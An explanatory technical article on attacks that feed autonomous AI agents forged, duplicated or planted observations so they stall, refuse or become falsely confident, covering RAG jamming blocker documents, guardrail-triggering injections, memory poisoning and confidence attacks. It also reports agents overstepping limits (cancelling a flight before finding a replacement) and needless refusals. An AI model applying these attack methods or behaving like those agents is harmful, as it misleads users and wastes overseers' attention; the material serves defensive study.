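# Adversarial observations that paralyse or falsely reassure an autonomous agent

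## How observations lead an agent to act, ask or stop

An autonomous agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. It takes in information, assesses the situation, and then acts, asks for help or stops. Examples include a program that reads about a software package before installing it and a car that brakes based on its radar readings. Most software agents today run on a large language model. A surrounding program, called the harness, connects the model to tools such as a search engine, a file system or a command line.

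An observation is anything the agent takes in from outside, such as a retrieved document, a tool's output, a file, a message or a sensor reading. Some observations come from attackers who want the agent to fail. A blocking attack makes the agent refuse, stall, loop or halt when it should have acted. A false-reassurance attack makes the agent confident in something false, so that it acts or stops checking. An agent that demands more proof before acting is harder to falsely reassure but easier to block, and much of the subject concerns this trade-off.

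### The agent loop and its openings

Security researchers often describe agents using a model from air combat. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd divided a fighter pilot's decisions into a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA), which Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan apply to AI in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*. An agent observes when it opens a web page or receives a tool's output, and orients when it updates its view of the task. It then decides whether to call another tool, deliver an answer, ask the user or give up. Whatever its action returns becomes the next observation. Physics limited an enemy who wanted to fool a pilot's radar to jamming it or hiding from it, whereas anyone who can write a web page can put false information in front of an agent. The agent can't simply be cut off from untrusted sources, because it has to read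 them to be useful.

An attacker can plant observations through many channels. *CAITLYN* (2026), a proposal for defending agents, assumes an adversary who can write any text into web pages, code repositories, shared files and the responses of third-party tools, and who watches the agent's public output to improve the next attempt. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents fetched for the question, so anyone who can add to the document store can influence what the model reads. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also lists the agent's memory. Where several agents work together, one attacker can register many false members, which is called a Sybil attack. In vehicles and industrial controllers, sensors are another channel. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, researchers at Google DeepMind group these attacks by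 target, with categories for perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics among agents and the human supervisor.

Some attacks bypass the agent's beliefs. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that a language model is given as data, and the model may follow them. The model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating them. An injected instruction can block an agent or falsely reassure it, but it does so by replacing the agent's decision rule. The calculations that follow describe attacks that leave the rule in place and corrupt its inputs.

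### Belief as a running sum

Suppose an agent is checking whether a software package is safe. The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the package is safe divided by its probability if the package is unsafe. If a scanner gives a clean result for 80% of safe packages and 20% of unsafe ones, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 4.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis (its probability divided by the probability that it is false) by the likelihood ratio of each new observation. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

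log-odds after n observations = prior log-odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + … + log LRₙ

An observation with a likelihood ratio above 1 raises the total, one below 1 lowers it, and one of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The sum is correct only if the observations are independent once the truth is fixed. Ten websites that repeat one press release count as one observation, and an agent that counts them as ten will be far too sure. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) uses the same sum for an agent that forecasts events, but multiplies the evidence by a coefficient that shrinks it when the observations overlap.

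The formula also shows how forgery misleads the agent. An attacker will write "this package is safe" whether or not it is, so the report carries no information and its true likelihood ratio is 1. The agent, unaware of the forgery, uses the likelihood ratio of 4 that would be right for an honest source, and so changes its belief without any real evidence.

### Two thresholds, and when to ask

An agent needs a rule for turning its beliefs into decisions. The simplest has two thresholds. The agent acts without further checks if its degree of belief reaches the upper one, called the action threshold, drops the matter if it falls below the lower one, and gathers more evidence in between.

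In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald worked out where to set the two thresholds at which an agent stops observing and accepts or rejects a claim. *TRACE* (2026), which applies Wald's test to deliberation among AI agents, gives the upper threshold as log((1 − β)/α) and the lower as log(β/(1 − α)), where α is the tolerated rate of accepting a false claim and β the tolerated rate of rejecting a true one. Setting both rates at 5% puts the thresholds at odds of 19 to 1 for the claim and 19 to 1 against it. For an agent that starts at even odds, those are beliefs of 95% and 5%. If the observations are independent, no other rule with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. An agent can also set a threshold by comparing the losses from each kind of mistake. If it loses 19 times as much by installing a bad package as by passing over a good one, it should install only when it is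 more than 95% confident that the package is good.

Between the thresholds the agent may also abstain, meaning it declines to answer or act, or hands the matter to a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares the expected losses from asking and continuing at every step. Asking incurs a fee, and the helper may be wrong too. Continuing uses another step but may bring evidence that makes asking unnecessary. At the last step, the agent should ask whenever its confidence in its own answer is below a single threshold. If the helper is right 98% of the time and the fee equals 3% of the loss from an error, that threshold is 95%. The paper also proves that more evidence does not, on average, move a correct Bayesian's belief up or down. This holds only while the observations come from the distributions the agent assumes, so an attacker who writes some of the observations can make the belief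 drift in a chosen direction.

### What language-model agents do instead

Few language-model agents have any of these components. The harness gives the model the task and everything it has read so far, and the model produces the next step. Any belief or threshold is implicit in that computation. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an explicit Bayesian controller above the models should decide when to query, escalate or stop. They concede that prompt-based orchestration "may well be implicitly Bayesian" and works well on short tasks where mistakes are easy to correct. Their case rests on long, high-stakes tasks, in which uncertainty accumulates and sources overlap.

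Murphy's forecasting agent comes closer to the formula than most, because it writes down a probability at each step, with the evidence for and against. One of its questions was whether the site WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run the agent began at 50%, fell to 5% after its first search, rose to 65% when it found the presidential order on the renaming, and stayed there through several inconclusive searches. As it submitted its forecast it dropped to 28%, with no new search result behind the move. The model had put together two things it had already read about how the site makes its maps. On the odds scale that is a shift of nearly a factor of five, as large as one fairly strong contrary source. It was also a good move, since the answer turned out to be no. Murphy then tried the orthodox method, with Bayes' rule doing the sum and a model estimating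 the likelihoods. It scored 65.7 on an accuracy index where the model's own updating scored 70.4. So the formula is better read as a standard for judging agents than as an account of their workings. (How far language models depart from it, and in which direction, is the matter of the next section.)

An agent may judge its observations useless and still not stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool and, usually, eight actions to answer questions that each required two facts. In some runs the tool failed and returned paragraphs that belonged to other questions. Where the researchers recorded the agents' judgments, the agents called these results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped to answer at most 7% of the questions. On the rest, they mostly kept searching until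 they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 received five such results in a row on 284 questions. It answered one of them when left to choose, but got 114 right when forced to answer at that point.

A high threshold alone does not explain the agents' behaviour. At the same step, the unaided open models were slightly less likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless results than after a run that included a useful one, whereas the accumulating evidence should have made them more likely to answer. When the researchers told the models how many actions they were allowed, the smaller models answered on the last one, whether the limit was eight or sixteen. The effective remedy was a rule in the harness, outside the model, that forced the agent to answer after five consecutive results the agent itself had judged useless. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that responded even partly to the evidence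 unaided, and it still used all its permitted actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have forced an earlier answer.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a related gap in small grid worlds, where models often represented the state of the task more reliably than their behaviour reflected it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, measured the decision to act or abstain using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and abstain in the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents announced that they could not proceed only after taking an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before discovering that no suitable replacement existed,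 so a threshold for stopping is useful only if the agent checks it before taking such a step.

### Where an attacker can push

Enough forged evidence against a true claim pushes the agent's belief, measured in log-odds, below the lower threshold, so the agent wrongly rejects the claim. A smaller amount keeps belief between the thresholds, where the agent gathers evidence until it runs out of time, money or steps, or refers the matter to a person unnecessarily. Both are blocking attacks. Forged evidence for a false claim can cause false reassurance by pushing belief above the upper threshold.

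Keeping an agent undecided does not require contrary evidence. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the agent's belief unchanged but still uses up a step. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that were not under attack, and irrelevant paragraphs alone kept most of them searching.

Computer security has older names for the two kinds of harm. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes an availability breakdown, which denies people timely and reliable access to a service, from an integrity violation, which makes the system produce what the attacker wants. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, applied this distinction to attacks that leave a model's prediction alone and change only how certain the model appears. Raising the uncertainty reduces availability, because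 a doctor who relies on a tumour-marking system has to recheck scans that were fine. Integrity is compromised when the attacker lowers the uncertainty, so that police using a crowd counter trust a figure that bad weather has made too low. They formulated the two attacks as the same optimisation problem with the sign reversed, but built only the overconfidence version.

An agent's visible behaviour does not always show which attack has taken place. A monitoring agent that sits idle because it is wrongly confident that there is no intruder has suffered false reassurance, even though it looks blocked.

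### The package example

Suppose an agent installs a software package if it is at least 95% sure that the package is safe (odds of at least 19 to 1). It starts at even odds and finds three honest, correct sources, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of its conclusion. The agent reads everything it has found before deciding and has no other sources to check.

If the package is safe, the odds come to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%, and the agent installs it. If an attacker adds one forged source that reports the package as dangerous, and the agent gives it the same weight as the others, the odds fall to 16 to 1, or 94.1%. The agent still correctly rates the package as very probably safe, but it stops because that probability is too low for it to go ahead with the installation.

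If the package is unsafe, the three honest sources put the odds that it is safe at 1 to 64. Five forged endorsements raise those odds to 16 to 1, which is still too low to reassure the agent, and a sixth raises them to 64 to 1. The attacker therefore needs six forgeries to reassure the agent, compared with one to block it.

The gap comes from the height of the threshold. Odds of 19 to 1 are worth about 2.1 sources of this weight. Three honest sources leave a safe package at +3, less than one source above the line, and an unsafe package at −3, more than five below it. A different threshold divides the distance differently:

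| Action threshold | Forged sources that block a safe package | Forged sources that pass an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 3 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 |
| 95% | 1 | 6 |
| 99% | 0 | 7 |

With a 99% threshold, the agent stalls even without an attacker, because three honest sources reach only 98.5%. With a 40% threshold, which might suit a minor, reversible step, falsely reassuring the agent becomes easier than blocking it. In every row, the forgeries needed to block and to reassure the agent add up to seven, so moving the threshold makes one attack harder and the other easier. More honest evidence makes both harder. With five honest sources and a 95% threshold, the attacker needs three forgeries to block the agent and eight to reassure it.

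These counts assume that the agent weighs everything before it decides. Under Wald's procedure, the agent stops reading as soon as the evidence crosses a threshold, so the order of the evidence matters a great deal. Three forged endorsements at the top of the search results take the agent from even odds to 64 to 1 before it has opened any honest warnings, so an attacker needs only three forgeries, rather than six, to reassure it falsely. A forged objection to a safe package also has to appear before a third honest source settles the question. If the agent can look further, one more honest source cancels that objection, so an attacker who wants to keep the agent undecided must add roughly one forgery for each further honest source. Pushing a safe package below the lower threshold, so that the agent rejects it, would take six forgeries, compared with one to leave the agent undecided.

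### What the attacker controls

So far the attacker has only added observations. Altering an observation has a stronger effect than adding one, because changing a favourable report to an unfavourable one removes a source from one side and adds it to the other. In the package example, when the agent reads all the sources and its threshold is 95%, altering one report blocks it and altering three falsely reassures it.

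An attacker who can only hide observations can still easily block the agent, because suppressing one of the three favourable reports leaves the odds at 16 to 1, too low for it to install. Hiding observations cannot by itself reassure this agent, because removing all three warnings only returns it to even odds, which are also too low. But hiding the warnings reduces the number of endorsements the attacker must forge from six to three.

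Copying honest sources' reports is harmless when those sources are all correct, but it can give a mistaken report too much weight. If one of the three honest sources had wrongly cleared the unsafe package, four extra copies of its report would carry the agent over the threshold, provided the agent counted each copy as new evidence. An agent's memory can also do some of this copying on its own, when a stored claim comes back in a later session and the agent takes it for fresh evidence.

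*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows that an attacker can change a victim's conclusions just by deleting and repeating true observations. The attacker gives each observation a whole-number weight in the Bayesian calculation: 0 deletes it, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a higher number repeats it that many times. To keep the tampering inconspicuous, the attack limits both the total number of changes and the repeats of any single observation. The victim applies Bayes' rule correctly but never considers that someone may have edited the data. With relatively few changes the attacker substantially shifted the victim's conclusions, and with more could steer them almost at will. The attack is white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the victim's model and data. Someone who plants pages on the open web usually knows much less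 about the agent that will read them, and has to guess how much weight it will give them.

Defences are usually designed for Byzantine sources, which may report anything, including whatever harms the agent most. Even these defences need some limit on the attacker's influence. If the attacker can add sources without end, no threshold below certainty protects the agent. If the agent will credit a single report with a likelihood ratio of 2,000, one forgery outweighs three honest warnings and leaves odds of 31 to 1 in favour of installing. Requiring agreement from a set number of sources (a quorum) and capping the likelihood ratio of any one report are meant to limit this influence, but both depend on how many separate sources the attacker can control.

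## How language models update on evidence and report confidence

The package example assumed an agent that gives every report its proper weight and errs only because it cannot tell which reports an attacker forged. Language models also get the weights wrong, though how badly depends on the test. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a series of flips from a biased coin. The models updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their error came from a poor starting belief. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) tried a wider range of problems and found that models generally violate the rule, but come much closer to it when they can reason at length and run code. An agent on the web usually gets its evidence as prose, without likelihoods that a program could multiply, so how well it weighs ordinary text matters a good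 deal.

### First answers and contradictions

Language models can stick to an answer they have given, yet abandon it when someone contradicts them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these two tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. A second prompt then gave advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. The second prompt showed the model its first answer in half of the conditions and hid it in the other half.

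Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. Showing the first answer raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although an answer the model has already given is not new evidence.

Contradiction had the opposite effect. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large takes it to 37%, and the model changes its answer. On a question with two options, advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the model's confidence at all. Gemma still abandoned its answer more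 often than not when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. GPT-4o showed both effects too. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in twelve models over more than ten million trials. They first measured how probable each answer was to a model on its own, then had an outside source propose an answer, and fitted the result to a modified version of Bayes' rule:

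final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + push from the evidence

A correct Bayesian gives its prior full weight (w = 1). On arithmetic problems, the models' weights lay between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model is 95% sure of the right answer, at odds of 19 to 1, and receives one false report that warrants a likelihood ratio of 4 against that answer. A Bayesian would still favour the right answer at nearly 5 to 1. A model with a weight of 0.4 would shrink its prior odds to about 3.2 to 1 before counting the report, and the report would then make it favour a wrong answer.

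The two studies seem to disagree about whether models resist changing their views, but Kawada and Kellis measured the prior without showing it to the model, which resembles the hidden condition of the latitude test. Most likely, a model readily abandons what it knows but has not written down, but keeps a conclusion that appears in its context as its own. An attacker can exploit either tendency, since it takes little effort to contradict an agent before it has committed to a conclusion, or to defend a false conclusion once the agent has recorded it.

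Overweighting contradictory evidence also reduces the number of forgeries an attacker needs in the package example. With five honest sources and a 95% threshold, the attacker needed three forged objections to stop the agent from installing a safe package. If the agent gives each objection twice the weight it should on the log-odds scale, two are enough. The same bias helps an attacker falsely reassure the agent, because when the agent has correctly judged a package unsafe, a forged endorsement is the contradictory evidence.

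### Ten copies of one claim

Suppose one website reports that a package is safe and nine others repeat its text. The report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Given that the original exists, the nine sites would have copied it whether the package was safe or not, so each copy is exactly as probable under one hypothesis as under the other and has a likelihood ratio of 1. On the log-odds scale:

correct total = log 4 + 9 × log 1 = log 4

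total if the agent takes the copies for independent reports = 10 × log 4

Starting from even odds, the agent should believe the claim at 4 to 1, or 80%. If it counts the ten copies as independent witnesses, it arrives at 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Three honest warnings should outweigh the single claim, but they still leave this agent at more than 16,000 to 1 in favour of installing. The error grows with every copy, and an attacker can make more copies with almost no effort.

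Real sources are seldom perfect copies of each other or fully independent. If their errors follow a normal distribution and any two sources have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives k sources as equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent sources, and adding more with the same correlation can never raise that above two.

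Language models often fail to distinguish repetition from independent agreement. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which one source repeating itself word for word swayed models as strongly as real agreement among several sources. Paraphrases of one claim also changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of different documents.

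Telling a model to count each source once, an obvious remedy for double counting, is correct only when a source's reports are pure copies of one another. Otherwise it throws away evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction in a setting where the right answer could be calculated exactly. A hidden fact had two possible values, and two sources each issued three reports about it. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, but the researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were uncorrelated, 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one when they were pure copies.

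Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases with uncorrelated errors, and this made their answers worse. Their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Following the instruction would add the same amount to a perfect reasoner's error, so the models' answers without it must have been close to correct already. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were uncorrelated, but improved them by about the same amount when the reports were copies.

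That result is encouraging about the strongest models' arithmetic, but the prompts told them which source each report came from and how far the reports depended on one another. Someone who plants ten pages will disguise both. Models may not use such clues even when they are visible. Shao and colleagues cite two studies in which models recognised that reports shared an origin, or that a source was unreliable, but did not reliably use that information.

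### Tone and apparent authority

How a claim reaches a model can affect how much weight the model gives it. In the arithmetic tests by Kawada and Kellis, models kept more of their own prior when a user proposed a number than when a tool returned it. A model's existing knowledge therefore protects it less against a forged tool output than against the same falsehood in a user's message. Models also more readily accepted wrong answers that they were prone to produce themselves. Two tools that are wrong equally often can therefore do very different amounts of damage, which checking their overall error rates would not reveal.

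Checking the claim does not necessarily stop a model from adopting it. In separate trials, the researchers asked models to judge a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the proposals they had correctly rejected. On held-out scientific problems, the rate reached 99.4%. Longer deliberation reduced adoption in only one model. The search agents of Zhang and colleagues similarly called their results useless but kept searching. A self-check protects an agent only if the harness acts on the verdict, for example by removing the rejected claim before the model continues.

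Assertive wording also makes a falsehood more likely to deceive a model. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which false statements introduced with phrases of certainty deceived models more often than similar statements introduced as guesses. The experiment is weak evidence about current agents because its models had fewer than eight billion parameters. But a Bayesian would give weight to a confident tone only if confident sources were more often right, and an attacker can sound as certain as anyone.

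### Memory as a planted prior

The running sum of log-odds begins with a prior, which for an agent with long-term memory includes anything stored in earlier sessions. Suppose an attacker plants a false note in the package-installing agent's memory that an earlier check found the package safe with 98.5% confidence. The agent now starts at 64 to 1 instead of even odds. Three genuine warnings bring it back to even odds, whereas without the note they would have brought it to 1 to 64. The attacker then needs only three more forgeries to get the package installed, instead of six. If the agent stops reading as soon as it crosses its 95% threshold, it installs the package without reading anything, because it starts above the threshold.

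An agent may also store a belief without recording its source. A claim it read on an unknown website can then look like its own conclusion, and models favour their own conclusions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had six open models assess identical answers, presented sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as a user's. The models assigned up to 26% more confidence to answers presented as their own. Presenting a model's own answer as a user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining, and a harness could plausibly present stored notes the same way.

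In a small test within the latitude study, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, a task it never failed, and then replaced its answer in the transcript with the wrong one. The model corrected the planted answer in only 74.5% of cases, even though it could check the answer by looking at the two numbers. Some of the cases also included advice that supported the error. A false note about a software package would be much harder for an agent to check.

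Beliefs can also drift without any forgery. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of persuasion by another model, GPT-5 had changed 72.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 27.2%. Reading long political texts changed 27.2% of Grok 4's positions on political questions and 6.7% to 18.4% of the other models'. The changes were smaller, at most 10.8%, when models researched the subject themselves.

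The researchers also had the models choose tools or actions that implied a position. Under persuasion, the models' stated positions changed in the early rounds, but their choices kept changing as the conversation lengthened. Someone who monitors only what an agent says could therefore conclude that its position has settled while its choices are still changing. The study is limited as evidence about planted memories because most of its questions have no agreed answer, so a change of position need not be an error, and because the models kept the text within one session rather than storing it for a later one.

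### Training models to update correctly

If models misweigh evidence, developers can try to train them out of it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can make models as Bayesian as their beliefs allow. But a model that applies Bayes' rule perfectly will still reach odds of a million to one if it believes that ten copies of one report are ten independent reports. Training could correct the weight a model gives to its prior or to a contradiction, but it can't tell the model where a report came from. Shao and colleagues describe a study that comes closer to addressing this problem. It trained models on relayed reports together with a record of how each had been passed on, an approach that requires a record the attacker can't forge.

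### Attacks that leave the answer alone

An attacker need not change what a model concludes. Many systems act on a prediction only when the model is confident in it, so changing the confidence is enough. Ledda and colleagues, whose division of these attacks into two kinds appeared earlier, define them for an input x, such as an image, and a measure U of the model's uncertainty about it. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a change too small to notice, whose size must stay below a limit ε:

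overconfidence attack: choose δ to minimise U(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ < ε

underconfidence attack: choose δ to maximise U(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ < ε

Whether the prediction is right does not enter the definition. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know the correct answer.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that are several years old. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) used knowledge of the right answers to lower a classifier's confidence where it was correct and raise it where it was wrong. Every predicted label stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy would not have revealed the attack. At the strongest setting they tried, one classifier was wrong on about 20% of its most confident predictions. In one example, the classifier mistook a pair of binoculars for a tank, and after the attack it was more confident that the binoculars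 were a tank than that a real tank was one.

Averaging several models gives little protection. Ledda and colleagues attacked groups of five networks, which are often used to estimate uncertainty from how much their members disagree. These groups were the least robust of the methods the team tested, because a small perturbation could make all five networks agree almost perfectly. Under attack, the uncertainty estimates were so unreliable that the system rejected familiar kinds of image before unfamiliar ones.

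Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared the two directions. They assumed an attacker who can only submit images and read the resulting confidence, and counted the queries needed to shift it by ten percentage points without changing the label. These are their averages for two types of classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs:

| Classifier | Starting confidence | Queries to lower it | Queries to raise it |
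|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80% | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| ResNet | 90% | 8.5 | 36.5 |
| Vision Transformer | 80% | 8.8 | 55.8 |
| Vision Transformer | 90% | 20.0 | 883.7 |

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it in these four comparisons and in the eight others, which used different images. Part of the gap comes from the percentage scale. In log-odds, going from 80% to 90% is one and a half times as far as going from 80% to 70%. That is enough to explain the ResNet's result from 80%, but not the Vision Transformer's, where raising confidence took more than six times as many queries. An attacker will generally find it easier to block such a system by lowering its confidence than to falsely reassure it by raising its confidence.

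*The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts both attacks to networks that classify the members of a graph, such as accounts linked by transactions. Training image classifiers on perturbed images, which is meant to stop attackers changing the labels they assign, offers a partial defence. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* that this training also limits how far an attacker can shift the classifiers' uncertainty. But it makes them less confident in general, so a system that consults a person whenever it is unsure would do so more often.

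### The stated confidence of language models

A language model can state its confidence, for instance by ending an answer with "80%". Many systems rely on this figure because users of commercial models often can't access the internal probabilities. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower the stated confidence by making small changes to questions while roughly preserving their meaning. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, and checked the results on GPT-4o and a larger Llama.

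Replacing words with synonyms lowered the stated confidence on 29% of questions. The average drop was 18.5 points on those questions and 5.8 points across all questions. A cruder method that also swapped and deleted words lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions. In some tests, sampling several answers and averaging their confidence made the drop larger. On one set of questions, the cruder method lowered Llama's confidence by 4 points when the model answered once and by almost 11 points when the researchers averaged several answers.

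Unlike the attacks on image classifiers, these attacks also changed the answers. Substituting synonyms changed 22% of the answers that had been correct, and the cruder method changed 42%. A language model's stated confidence and its answer are therefore hard to change separately, at least with these methods, and someone checking the answers would have a better chance of noticing the attack. The attacker in these experiments edited the question or the standing instructions, but someone who plants a web page usually controls neither. The experiments did not test how much a planted page can change the model's stated confidence.

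They also did not try the opposite attack, raising a model's stated confidence, and there is less evidence on it. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies short phrases that accompany overconfident reasoning and adds them to prompts to induce it. Suppressing the phrases brought confidence closer to accuracy for most of the models, which suggests that the wording contributes to the overconfidence.

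A language model's stated confidence is unreliable even when nobody is attacking the model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that commercial models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) concludes that a reasoning model cannot rely on its stated confidence to decide which lines of thought to abandon.

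### Asking for help only when unsure

Many designs for safer agents have the agent ask a human for help when it is unsure. The agent uses its confidence to decide whether help is worth asking for, so anything that distorts its confidence also affects that decision.

In the earlier example of a helper who charges a fee, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 95%. If an attacker lowers a correct confidence of 97% by three points, about half the average drop that synonyms produced, the agent asks a needless question. One such question does little harm, but thousands exhaust the people who answer them and keep the agent waiting, which is a blocking attack. If the attacker instead raises a doubtful 90% to 96%, the agent doesn't ask, and nobody hears of the case. The two attacks also work together, because a reviewer busy with harmless questions has less time for the dangerous ones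 that do arrive.

The agent also tends to ask for advice at the wrong moments when no attacker is involved. If models are overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones, the agent will ask for advice on problems it could solve alone and not on the ones where it needs help. Better uncertainty estimates may not be enough to fix this. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) notes that accurately predicting an agent's failure does not by itself make an intervention effective, and it tests 14 ways of estimating uncertainty by whether they help to choose when and how to intervene.

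*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that help is most useful before the agent commits itself. It may become less useful as the side effects of the agent's actions accumulate. A harness can therefore require a person's approval before every irreversible step, however confident the agent is. An attacker then gains nothing by raising the agent's confidence at that point, but the person has to respond every time and may see the same forged evidence as the agent.

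## Observations that stop an agent

In the package example, the attacker blocked the agent by forging evidence against a true claim. Most blocking attacks researchers have built against language models don't dispute the facts. Instead, the planted text makes the model conclude that it lacks information, triggers a safety refusal, makes a finished task look unfinished, or creates a conflict that the agent can't settle. The harm depends on what the surrounding software does when it gets no answer.

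### Apparent lack of information

A RAG system should decline to answer when its documents don't contain the answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) describes jamming, an attack that exploits this caution. The attacker adds one "blocker" document to the collection. The system retrieves it alongside genuine documents, and the model then declines to answer a question that it could answer before. A business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary. Users have little reason to be suspicious, because models often decline to answer and a refusal contains no claim to check.

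The attacker in this study could add and edit one document, question the system and read its replies. The attacker knew the exact question to block, but not which language model the system used or how it searched its documents. Each blocker had one part that ensured the system retrieved it and another that stopped the answer. The researchers refined the second part by trial and error. They tried to make the system refuse for one of three reasons: the documents held too little information, an answer might be harmful, or an answer might be false or misleading. The blockers contained no instructions to the model, so a filter for injected commands would have found none.

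The system retrieved five documents for each question, and more than 97% of the time one was the blocker and the other four were genuine. A question counted as jammed only if the system answered it before the attack and not afterwards. Across six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the blockers jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, depending on the model, the document collection, the search method and the kind of refusal. The range was 58% to 72% for Llama 2 7B and 28% to 45% for Mistral 7B.

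A document that carries no information about the question has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a correct Bayesian should ignore it and answer from the four genuine documents. The researchers checked that the blocker's content caused the refusals, and not merely the loss of the fifth genuine document. Retrieving ten documents instead of three cut the attack's success rate against Vicuna 7B from 72% to 26%, but against Llama 2 7B only from 60% to 51%.

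Blockers made for the small models jammed only 0% to 13% of questions on larger ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is weak evidence that larger models resist jamming, because it tests only whether a blocker made for one model works on another. In a ten-question test, blockers built directly against the target model jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. All the models in the study date from 2023 or 2024, so these rates are not good estimates for current systems.

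Shafran and colleagues found that, of the three 7B models they compared, those with higher scores on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness, were easier to jam. Llama 2 7B had the best overall score and produced the least toxic text, and it was also the easiest to jam. They suggest that such scores partly reward a model for refusing when an answer might be harmful, so a high-scoring model needs less provocation to refuse. Three small models are not much evidence, and the benchmark had scored a modified version of one of them. Rankings from other safety benchmarks showed no consistent relation to jamming. The explanation also fits refusals on grounds of harm better than it fits replies that the documents contain too little information.

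The blockers in this study would be easy to catch because they looked like gibberish. Their average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents. Fluent blockers written by GPT-4 would pass a perplexity filter, but they jammed fewer questions, between 1% and 53%. Rewording the user's question before the search also cut the original blockers' success rate to 16% or less. An attacker who can predict the rewordings could prepare for them, but with more effort.

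### Triggered guardrails

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, targeted the safety refusal directly. They planted text containing a request that any safety-trained model should refuse, worded to draw the model's attention away from the user's question and towards that request. The model then refused to answer at all, even though the user's question was harmless. The redirecting words make this a form of indirect prompt injection, but the attacker wants the model to refuse the planted request, not carry it out.

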